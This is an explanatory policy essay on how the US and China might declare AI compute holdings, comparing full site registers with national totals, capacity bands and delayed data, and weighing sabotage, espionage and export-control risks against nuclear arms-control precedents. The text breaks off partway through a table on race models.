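# Declaring AI compute to a rival power: national totals, capacity bands and delayed data compared with full site lists

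## What a compute declaration is and how it can be made less revealing

A compute declaration is a formal report in which a state tells another state, or an international body, how much AI computing power it holds. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which data centres hold by the thousand. The United States and China, where companies do most frontier AI work, exchange no such reports. If the two governments ever agreed to limit AI development, or just to watch each other more closely, they would probably need such declarations early on.

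The hard part is deciding how much detail to give. A list of every data centre and the chips in each lets inspectors visit the sites and count the chips. It also gives a rival's military the sites' coordinates, and the rival's planners a fair idea of which side is ahead and by how much. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves a state is keeping its word may also help an opponent in a war or a race.

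### Chips, units and clusters

AI chips differ widely in speed, so a bare count of them means little. Chips are usually converted into a number of H100s, the H100 being a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The paper contains a full draft treaty and was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. The draft also expresses the unit as total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, giving 989 × 16 = 15,824 for an H100. Quoting a chip's speed on shorter numbers therefore doesn't inflate its score. An H100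 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so its score stays about the same. A chip with half the score of an H100 counts as half an H100-equivalent, and a country's total is the sum across all its chips.

The unit measures only speed. It leaves out memory, which also matters in training, though Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less. It also does not show how the chips are used, so a million H100-equivalents answering customers' questions count the same as a million training a new model. Compute is therefore an imperfect guide to the capability gap, the difference between what the leading power's AI and the lagging power's AI can do.

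A cluster is a set of chips that can work together. Under the draft, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to share a workload. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so the bandwidth test should not apply to households.

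A national total also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by user. The draft makes each party responsible for the clusters within its own jurisdiction, so chips that a Chinese company rents remotely in a third country would appear in the host's declaration (if the host had joined) and not in China's. This matters in practice. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Counting chips by user would include those a country rents abroad, but it would require cloud companies' records.

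### A worked case

Some invented numbers, which are not estimates of any real country's holdings, make the choices easier to compare. State A, the leading power, has 9 million H100-equivalents at 60 sites. State B, the lagging power, has 2.5 million at 40 sites. A has 3.6 times as much compute as B, and its sites average 150,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 62,500 for B's. The violation each side wants to catch is a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the other's territory.

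A hundred thousand is small beside either stock: about 1.1% of A's and 4% of B's. As a machine it is enormous. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which their draft bans training outright. The hidden cluster has 6,250 times that capacity. At the same efficiency it would finish in under three hours. (Keeping so many chips that busy on one job is difficult, so call it an afternoon.)

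A declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something the state declared is false, or incomplete, meaning that the state left out something it was required to declare. These failures call for different checks. If State B reports 50,000 H100-equivalents at a site that holds 150,000, the declaration is incorrect, and an inspector who counts the chips there will find out. If B reports accurate figures for 40 sites but omits a 41st, the declaration is incomplete, and counting chips at the declared sites will not reveal the missing one.

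Completeness is much the harder of the two to establish. Scher and colleagues say secret projects on undeclared chips are a significant challenge for their own scheme, which would rely on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections (visits that one side can demand on suspicion) to find them. They think data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably track sites as small as about 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The violation in the worked case would therefore be conspicuous in a single building, but less so if its owner split it among ten.

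### The register in the draft agreement

Article V of the draft treaty is the fullest published model of a compute declaration. The treaty as a whole is drastic, since a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and monitor the chips that could perform them. But two states could adopt a register like the one in Article V without restricting training.

It covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a quantity of hardware that cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must give the Coalition Technical Body, which is the treaty's inspectorate, a register of all such clusters. For the chips in each, the register must include:

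- the location;
- the type and quantity;
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available;
- the interconnects, meaning the links that join the chips.

An updated register must follow at least every 90 days.

Inspectors need a site's location to visit it, and the chip type to convert a count of chips into H100-equivalents. Serial numbers guard against a state showing the same chips at two sites on different days. The interconnects indicate whether the chips in a building could train one large model together or only run many small jobs in parallel.

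Other rules keep the register current between updates. A party must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for the inspectorate's approval. Broken or surplus chips count as working until the inspectorate has certified their destruction, so a state cannot report 20,000 chips as scrapped and secretly install them elsewhere. If a party spreads its chips over more sites than inspectors can cover, the inspectorate may require it to consolidate them.

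The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise. In about a week, that many chips can perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft starts to monitor training, but they are impractically slow for training runs near the banned size. Very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues expect even this threshold to be challenging to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find, but say it might have to drop to 8.

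They also concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information. One precedent they cite, the 1991 START I treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, suggests how earlier rivals handled this risk. The United States and the Soviet Union put the exchange of site coordinates and diagrams into a classified side agreement, so each government learned where the other's declared weapons were but the public did not. Article V, however, has no lighter tier that would let a state declare only a national total.

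### Four ways to reveal less

A state that finds such a register too revealing can combine the sites, round the figures, delay the data or restrict who reads them.

Combining means adding sites together before reporting. State A could report its 60 sites as a single national total of 9 million H100-equivalents, or it could give subtotals by province or company. Combining removes the addresses but does not hide the lead, which a national total reveals exactly.

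Rounding replaces an exact number with a range. If the agreed capacity band ran from 1 million to 10 million, State A and State B would file identical declarations even though their capacities differ by a factor of 3.6. A state can also round without combining its sites into a total. It could name all 60 locations and give only a band for each, so a rival would know where every site was but only roughly how much capacity it had.

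A delayed declaration is accurate for some past date. Suppose State A doubled its stock over the past year and today gives State B its list from twelve months ago. State B sees a total of 4.5 million, which is half the current figure. The delay hides recent growth but does little to hide locations, since a data centre that existed a year ago is almost certainly still in the same place. Only sites that opened after the cut-off date stay hidden.

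Restricting access keeps the declaration complete but limits who sees it. State A might show its full list only to the inspectorate, or to a few named officials from State B in a guarded room. The draft agreement has similar rules for the data that developers use in monitored training runs. Inspectors get supervised access, with logs of who looked at what and protections against copying, and they may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. Negotiators could write the same rules for a chip register. Any reader could still leak the list, and a leaked address cannot be made secret again.

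Each of these choices changes a different property of the declaration, so a state can mix them freely. It can even file several versions of one list at the same time. State A might settle on something like this:

| Reader | Sites | Figures | Age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | One national total | Band of 1 to 10 million | One year |
| State B's government | Totals by region | To the nearest 100,000 | Six months |
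| The inspectorate | All 60, with addresses | Exact | Current |

Under this arrangement, State B would have a decent estimate of State A's lead as of six months ago but no addresses, while inspectors could still visit any of the 60 sites. A negotiator could change any cell without changing the others. State A might also apply the delay site by site, disclosing a few addresses to State B each year. Even the Article V register falls slightly short of full disclosure, because it omits clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer and can be three months out of date when the next one arrives.

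### Where the two governments stand

Washington and Beijing have so far announced no regime for declaring compute. They held their first AI talks in September 2026, under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The visit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet next by November, and a channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear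 which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

A government uses an incident channel when something has gone wrong and it decides to report it. A declaration would arrive on a fixed schedule whether or not anything had happened, and the other side could check its contents.

The plans for November did not move closer to an exchange of compute data. The dialogue was to cover the sharing of testing methods and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public reporting does not make clear whether that round took place separately, but President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety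 risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions any exchange of figures on chips or data centres.

Ng (2026) describes a warm meeting between Trump and Xi amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

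## What the leading and lagging powers fear a declaration would show

Before filing a compute declaration, a government will want to know what the other side's analysts could do with each entry. The greatest risk for a leading power is that the data would help a rival attack it, spy on it or catch up. A lagging power has more to fear from proof of how far behind it is, and from questions about where its chips came from.

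### What each field gives away

In the worked case, the national totals of 9 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents show that State A leads State B by 3.6 to 1. Two totals a year apart also show how fast each side is growing and whether the gap is widening or narrowing. If A doubles its stock in a year while B's grows by half, A's advantage widens to 4.8 to 1. A country can add only chips that it made, bought openly or smuggled in, so a rival that knows the total increase and two of these amounts can estimate the third.

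The number of sites shows how concentrated a country's compute is. An attacker who destroyed ten average sites would remove a sixth of A's capacity, or a quarter of B's. Addresses would make such an attack possible. An attacker could also use them to find the substation that powers a building, the cables that serve it and the people who work there.

Chip types show how modern a country's stock is and how much of it came from abroad. A manufacturer can use a serial number to trace a chip to its first buyer. The owner field shows whether a chip belongs to a cloud company or an army, and the use field shows whether it is used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The Article V register described earlier lists chip types and serial numbers, but not owners or uses.

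| Field | What a rival learns | Leading power's fear | Lagging power's fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | The ratio between the two stocks | Proof of a lead that spurs the other side | Proof of weakness, and a worse bargaining position |
| Growth rate | Whether the gap is widening | A surge that looks like a bid for dominance | Evidence of how well export controls work |
| Number of sites | How many attacks would do serious damage | Dependence on a few very large sites | The same, with less capacity to spare |
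| Location | Where to strike, eavesdrop or recruit | Sabotage and spying | Sabotage and spying |
| Chip type | Age, quality and maker | Hardware flaws that a rival could exploit | Reliance on foreign chips |
| Serial number | Where each chip was first sold | Little, apart from supply routes | Exposure of smuggled chips and their sellers |
| Owner | Which firms and agencies hold compute | Exposure of military and intelligence computing | A list of firms to sanction |
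| Use | What the chips do, and for whom | Sites marked out as military targets | Exposure of chips rented abroad |

### The leading power's fears

The best-known argument that rivals would attack AI sites comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (a technology entrepreneur). The argument, restated in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), is about superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone had it could develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces might no longer deter it. Rivals could not trust its promise to behave when their survival was at stake, so they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded, which might deter the state from trying. *Superintelligence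 Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training runs and, if that failed, escalate to physical attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are vulnerable to both, because security at most laboratories is lax and the biggest data centres are too large and hot to bury easily.

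*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that rival powers let each other see their data centres and build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. A site list would provide this transparency and show how close the data centres are to cities. But it would also help a rival target them, and the government filing the list may not be reassured by the promise of stability.

People can expect such attacks without favouring MAIM. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to superintelligence, partly because a race might provoke a war. They think a nuclear-armed rival could decide that a limited strike on American data centres and chip factories, especially one using conventional weapons or cyberattacks, was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

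Data centres have since been attacked in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran responded to military force by inflicting economic pain, which exposed AI data centres as a weak point, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran said it was targeting Amazon's hub in Bahrain because the company's platform supported the US military's use of AI. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* reported in July that satellite images supported Iran's latest claim of a strike. Critics of the war also link the targeting to military use. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the Gulf's data centres serve the US military as well as civilian customers.

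Iran did this without a compute declaration. The sites were large commercial buildings whose addresses were hardly secret, and Iran cited their use. For sites whose locations are already known, declaring their use may therefore be more dangerous than declaring their location. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the general point that disclosing information does no harm if a rival's intelligence agencies would have found it out anyway. If intelligence services can track sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, as the draft treaty considers likely, a site list would mostly reveal smaller sites and the contents of the large ones.

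#### Replies to the sabotage argument

Most of the many objections to MAIM concern whether the threat would deter anyone. Peter Wildeford titled his answer *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research institute object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. (Hendrycks and Khoja report both objections.) In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, finds the red lines unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

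The political obstacles are large too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would need security good enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing models, yet poor enough for a rival state to look inside and interfere. It adds that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that even sabotage has usually happened in wartime.

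Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. They say threats can be useful even if they fail to stop a rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also say that many of the dangers critics attribute to MAIM would exist in any race for superintelligence.

A government deciding whether to hand over a site list can take less reassurance from the objections than they seem to offer. If the threat of sabotage would not deter a determined state, its rival may end up carrying it out. The political obstacle should reassure the government most, because a strike on American or Chinese soil would risk a war between nuclear powers, whereas Bahrain was a much less dangerous target for Iran.

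In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of how close a state is to superintelligence. This objection applies to declared national totals as well as site addresses. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts. Overestimating a rival's progress could start a conflict. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips, concluding that China is surging ahead and launching sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

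If State A declares only its total stock of chips and that total doubles, State B cannot tell whether the new chips are being used to serve customers or to train a dangerous model. Declaring how the chips are used would help B tell the difference, if B believed the declaration, but it would also reveal which sites are military.

Making AI infrastructure harder to knock out would lower the stakes of a declaration, because a leaked address matters less if the country can lose the building and carry on. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by increasing resilience, drawing on steps that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Michael Mazarr's essay for another RAND project, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. But *Against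 racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Attackers also need a site's address more for a missile strike than for a cyberattack.

#### Spying, secret computing and a visible lead

A site list can help an intruder even in peacetime. Harack and colleagues note that a state planning a cyberattack might benefit from knowing where the relevant hardware is. They also say that armed forces that regard AI chips as a crucial part of their strength will not want a rival to know where all the chips are.

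*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's supply chains could end up with Chinese "trojan horses" inside American data centres. A field-by-field hardware inventory would show anyone who had planted such a device where the affected equipment was installed.

The obvious remedy is to keep secret work out of declared buildings. Katzke and Futerman suggest separating the clusters that would train superintelligence from the chips that run military AI, so that inspecting the training clusters reveals little about the military systems. Harack and colleagues expect businesses to be less concerned than armies about others knowing their locations. But commercial and military computing overlap. If an intelligence agency rents capacity from an ordinary cloud company, the owner field shows only the company, but an honest answer in the use field exposes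 the agency.

The leading power may also prefer not to prove how far ahead it is. Katzke and Futerman list three conditions under which a state might race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can still win. They consider secrecy unlikely at the scale required. Official figures of 9 million for State A and 2.5 million for State B would make it harder for B to think it can still win. Even if B responded only by spending more on chips, A would be worse off.

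### The lagging power's fears

The same comparison would show that State B is behind, which could weaken its position in negotiations over a cap on compute. A has more reason to accept a strict cap if it thinks B may soon overtake it, so B's negotiators would want A to believe this is possible. A verified total of 2.5 million would make it harder to believe. A could also propose freezing both stocks at their declared levels, which would write its 3.6-to-1 advantage into the treaty.

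Harack and colleagues mention that verification could expose a state that is bluffing about its power. The Soviet Union was in this position in the 1950s. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed the plan, known as Open Skies, as a cover for espionage. His objection had some basis, since the United States badly wanted the photographs. But the Soviet Union was also well behind in long-range bombers and nuclear weapons, and good photographs would have shown it.

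Secrecy then let Khrushchev exaggerate Soviet strength. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, he boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers able to reach the United States. The United States was in fact ahead. Concealment had given Moscow a few years of apparent strength, but it had also helped justify an American build-up that Moscow could not quickly match.

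A lagging power may instead want to look weaker than it is. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers suggests that China might understate its AI progress to avoid being sabotaged. Whether a state would rather overstate or understate its strength probably depends on whether it expects to catch up. Either way, it has a reason to avoid declaring a figure that others can check.

China has long treated nuclear numbers in this way, and has never published the size of its arsenal. Its officials say that a clear statement of intentions, above all its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, matters more than warhead numbers. They also say that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts before smaller powers join in. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join American–Russian talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's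 level. Chinese strategists also speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which Katzke and Futerman describe as depending on mutual vulnerability.

This reasoning applies only partly to chips. Uncertainty about a small nuclear force protects it, because an attacker who can't be sure of destroying every warhead must fear retaliation. Undeclared chips provide no comparable threat of retaliation. But the objection to equal disclosure between unequal powers still largely applies to compute, because identical declarations harm the weaker side more if its main protection is that nobody knows how weak it is.

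### Export controls and rented chips

Chips also differ from warheads in that the United States is trying to limit how many China can get. A Chinese declaration would show how well that effort is working.

The restriction on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the restriction is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by using chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. The rule also requires licences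 for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Qualifying customers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

If a treaty counted chips by user, China would have to report the overseas chip rentals that Washington had just moved to restrict. If it counted them by location, the host country would declare those chips instead, but a declaration that listed the main customers would still reveal who was renting them. Beijing therefore has good reason to prefer counting by location and to resist any requirement to name customers.

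A more detailed declaration makes smuggled chips easier to trace. Suppose State B has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.5 million are made domestically, 700,000 are licensed imports and 300,000 are smuggled. State A issued the import licences, so it knows the licensed figure, but it can only roughly estimate B's own production, at between 1.1 and 1.9 million. If B declares only its total, A can work out that between zero and 700,000 are smuggled, which is grounds for suspicion but little else.

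If B also declares chip types, A can see that B holds 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign chips, subtract the 700,000 that A licensed, and find that exactly 300,000 are unlicensed. Serial numbers would then lead A to the distributors who sold those chips, and A would probably cut off B's supply.

Even an honest declaration with no smuggled chips in it could hurt B. If the total is low, officials in A will conclude that export controls are working and should stay. If it is higher than A's exports and estimates can explain, they will conclude that chips are getting past the controls and that the controls need tightening. B's best hope is to show a large stock of good domestically made chips, which would suggest that the controls are pointless, though A might just as easily respond by restricting the machines that make them. A treaty could forbid using declared data to enforce export controls,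 but A's officials would still know what B had declared.

### Why states disclosed their nuclear sites

States have nevertheless handed over information that seems at least as dangerous. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that worries about disclosing data centres' locations resemble ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Nearly all states have told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, where their nuclear energy facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and then under START I and New START.

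The United States and the Soviet Union came to accept inspections slowly. In the SALT I talks, which produced the first limits on their arsenals in 1972, the Soviets rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. Later treaties let inspectors come close to sensitive equipment under strict precautions. Under New START, hosts opened the front ends of their missiles but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Baker quotes a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency that found no substantiated case of its inspectors' information leaking since 1970.

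Baker is optimistic about checking AI, but he writes that states tend to give AI security a lower priority than nuclear weapons, so they are probably less willing to accept the burdens of inspection. His optimism also depends on someone first developing ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing its data and software.

The precedent is weakest in a crisis. Baker notes that START I let either side suspend almost the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them. Mobile missiles could leave their declared bases and submarines could put to sea, making the disclosed locations out of date when they became dangerous to have shared. A state that disclosed its data centres would not have this protection, because it cannot move a site that draws hundreds of megawatts.

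Declaring a site to inspectors has not protected it either. In June 2025, after Baker wrote, Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Foreign governments had known about the plants for years, so it would be wrong to blame the declarations for the attack. Still, officials deciding whether to hand over a site list are likely to remember the bombing.

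Baker's argument still seems mostly right about location. The largest data centres are already visible to satellites, and many belong to companies that advertise them, as no one did with missile bases. The argument is weaker for a state that fears exposing the gap between itself and its rival. When Moscow agreed to disclosure in 1987, it had much less weakness to hide than in 1955, because it had long since reached rough nuclear parity and American satellites had been photographing its bases for a quarter of a century.

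### Which fears a national total removes

If both states declare only totals, the fears about location largely go away. State B gets no addresses from State A and would have to find targets with its own satellites and spies. A total also doesn't separate out military chips or list owners' names. It includes no serial numbers that could identify smuggled chips, although, as the subtraction above shows, it can still raise suspicions about them.

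Exact totals would not ease fears about the size of the gap, since they show the 3.6-to-1 ratio as plainly as site lists would. In this respect they are worse than declaring nothing. Suppose A's intelligence agencies had estimated B's stock at 2 to 5 million. Some officials in A would have planned for 5 million, and B may have benefited from their caution. Once B declares 2.5 million and A believes it, those officials no longer have reason to plan for 5 million.

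An agreement to exchange exact totals would therefore suit State A better than State B. It would remove State A's worst fear, that someone will attack its sites, but require State B to confirm in writing how far behind it is.

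## Whether hiding the gap makes rivals safer

State B would rather not confirm how far behind it is, and vaguer figures would let it avoid doing so. It is less clear whether they would make the two countries safer. Political scientists and economists have modelled the problem in two ways. Some ask how much access a state can give an inspector who may later be its enemy. Others ask how rivals' knowledge of each other affects the risks they take in a race for a dangerous technology. Their answers differ, partly because they consider different kinds of secrets.

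### A model of the transparency–security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) propose that states rarely agree to limit arms because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Arming is expensive, and two states could usually negotiate the same result without it. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't explain why states so rarely do this, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

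In the model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly arm. These labels match the worked case, where B might arm by building a hidden cluster. The two bargain in rounds over a disputed prize. In each round A either makes an offer or takes a costly action, which could be war, sabotage, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in arming.

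An investment costs B k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once and lets B demand better terms. If the investment fails, A still notices the attempt with probability τ. While B stays closed, τ depends on A's satellites and spies. Opening up raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

A deal has to meet two conditions. The first, the transparency requirement, is that B must not gain by cheating in secret:

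δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

N is what B gets once armed, P is what it gets if A catches and punishes it, and δ is the weight each state puts on the next round relative to this one. S is the surplus, the value the deal saves compared with the punishment. The left side is B's expected loss from exposure, and the right side is its expected gain from trying.

The second condition, the security requirement, arises because either state can abandon the deal. A can use what it has learned to attack or out-arm B, and B can expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal must be worth at least as much to each state as abandoning it, so it fails if these two alternatives are together worth more than the total value the two states have to share.

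To see how the conditions interact, suppose the prize is worth 10 points a round and δ is 0.9, which makes the whole future worth 100 points. B loses 2 points each time it tries to arm, and succeeds 20% of the time. Without a deal, the two fall into an arms race that leaves A with 54 points and B with 40, and wastes the other 6. If B arms first, it gets 70.

B's expected gain from cheating is then 0.9 × 0.2 × (70 − 40) − 2 = 3.4 points. If A's own intelligence agencies would detect 30% of failed attempts, B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) × 6, or about 2.4 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so B would cheat, and there is no deal unless B discloses more.

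Suppose every extra ten percentage points of detection shifts half a point from B to A in any later conflict. If B opens up enough to raise detection to 70%, A could expect 56 points from a conflict and B 38. B's expected loss from cheating rises to 4.1 and its expected gain to only 3.8, so it complies. A's exit is worth 0.9 × 56 = 50.4 and B's is worth 39.4. With the 10 points at stake in the current round, the total is 99.8, just within the 100 available, so the deal holds.

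Now suppose B loses a full point from the same improvement in detection. At 70%, A could expect 58 points from a conflict, and the exits and the current round add up to 101.6, so A would do better to exploit what it knows. Less openness would reduce the fear of this, but then B would cheat.

| Points shifted to A per ten percentage points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that A would not exploit | Result |
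|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 60% | 74% | A deal is possible |
| One point | 71% | 52% | No level of openness works |

With no shift, 54% would be enough. Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off, some less-than-perfect level of openness always supports a deal, however tempting cheating is.

Leaving detail out of a declaration therefore helps if it reduces the information's military value to the rival more than it reduces the rival's ability to detect violations. If it reduces both at the old rate, the two states face the same trade-off as before, and in the second row of the table no level of detail allows an agreement. In a version of their model where each side can arm and monitor, Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that a severe trade-off for either state is enough to rule out an agreement.

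### Iraq's palaces and Britain's cupboard

The first test of the theory is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it depended on inspections because its own intelligence could not provide that proof. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

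The same inspections could have got Saddam killed. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal protection. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger the inspectors posed to the regime.

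Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspectors and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about inspectors is persuasive, but the claim about the war is harder to accept, since a government already working to remove Saddam might have kept trying to remove him even after a clean report.

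Iraq's fears about its buildings, guards and routines were the kind that a site list raises. Declaring only a total does not look much better, because Washington did not believe Iraq when it correctly declared a total of zero before the invasion.

Britain between the world wars was nearer to State B's position, because it feared exposing weakness. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the Admiralty was confident it would hear of one. But conscripts and civil aircraft could quickly become soldiers and bombers, so limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and France insisted on having them.

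Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerously low level, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers also worried about how France would react, since Britain had promised at Locarno to help protect it from a German attack. French inspectors who saw how low the stocks were would have doubted that promise. The powers never agreed limits on land or air forces.

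An exact compute total would reveal this kind of hidden weakness even if no inspector entered the country. But the British papers also show that secrecy preserved the value of a guarantee that Britain could not easily have honoured, and France based its security partly on that guarantee.

The largest AI clusters are hard to hide, but one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces, as Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026). An inspector checking one use may therefore learn about the others.

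Negotiators can sometimes make the trade-off less severe. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access. American negotiators devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. In the invented example, this would mean that B lost fewer points for each gain in detection.

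### What rivals do when they know the score

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger is that one state will use the other's information against it. Race models leave out attacks and describe how fast and carelessly rivals will develop a technology that could harm everyone.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score always wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures the enmity between teams.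 At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The model compares three states of knowledge. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own; each may know only its own; or all may know everyone's. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
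|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
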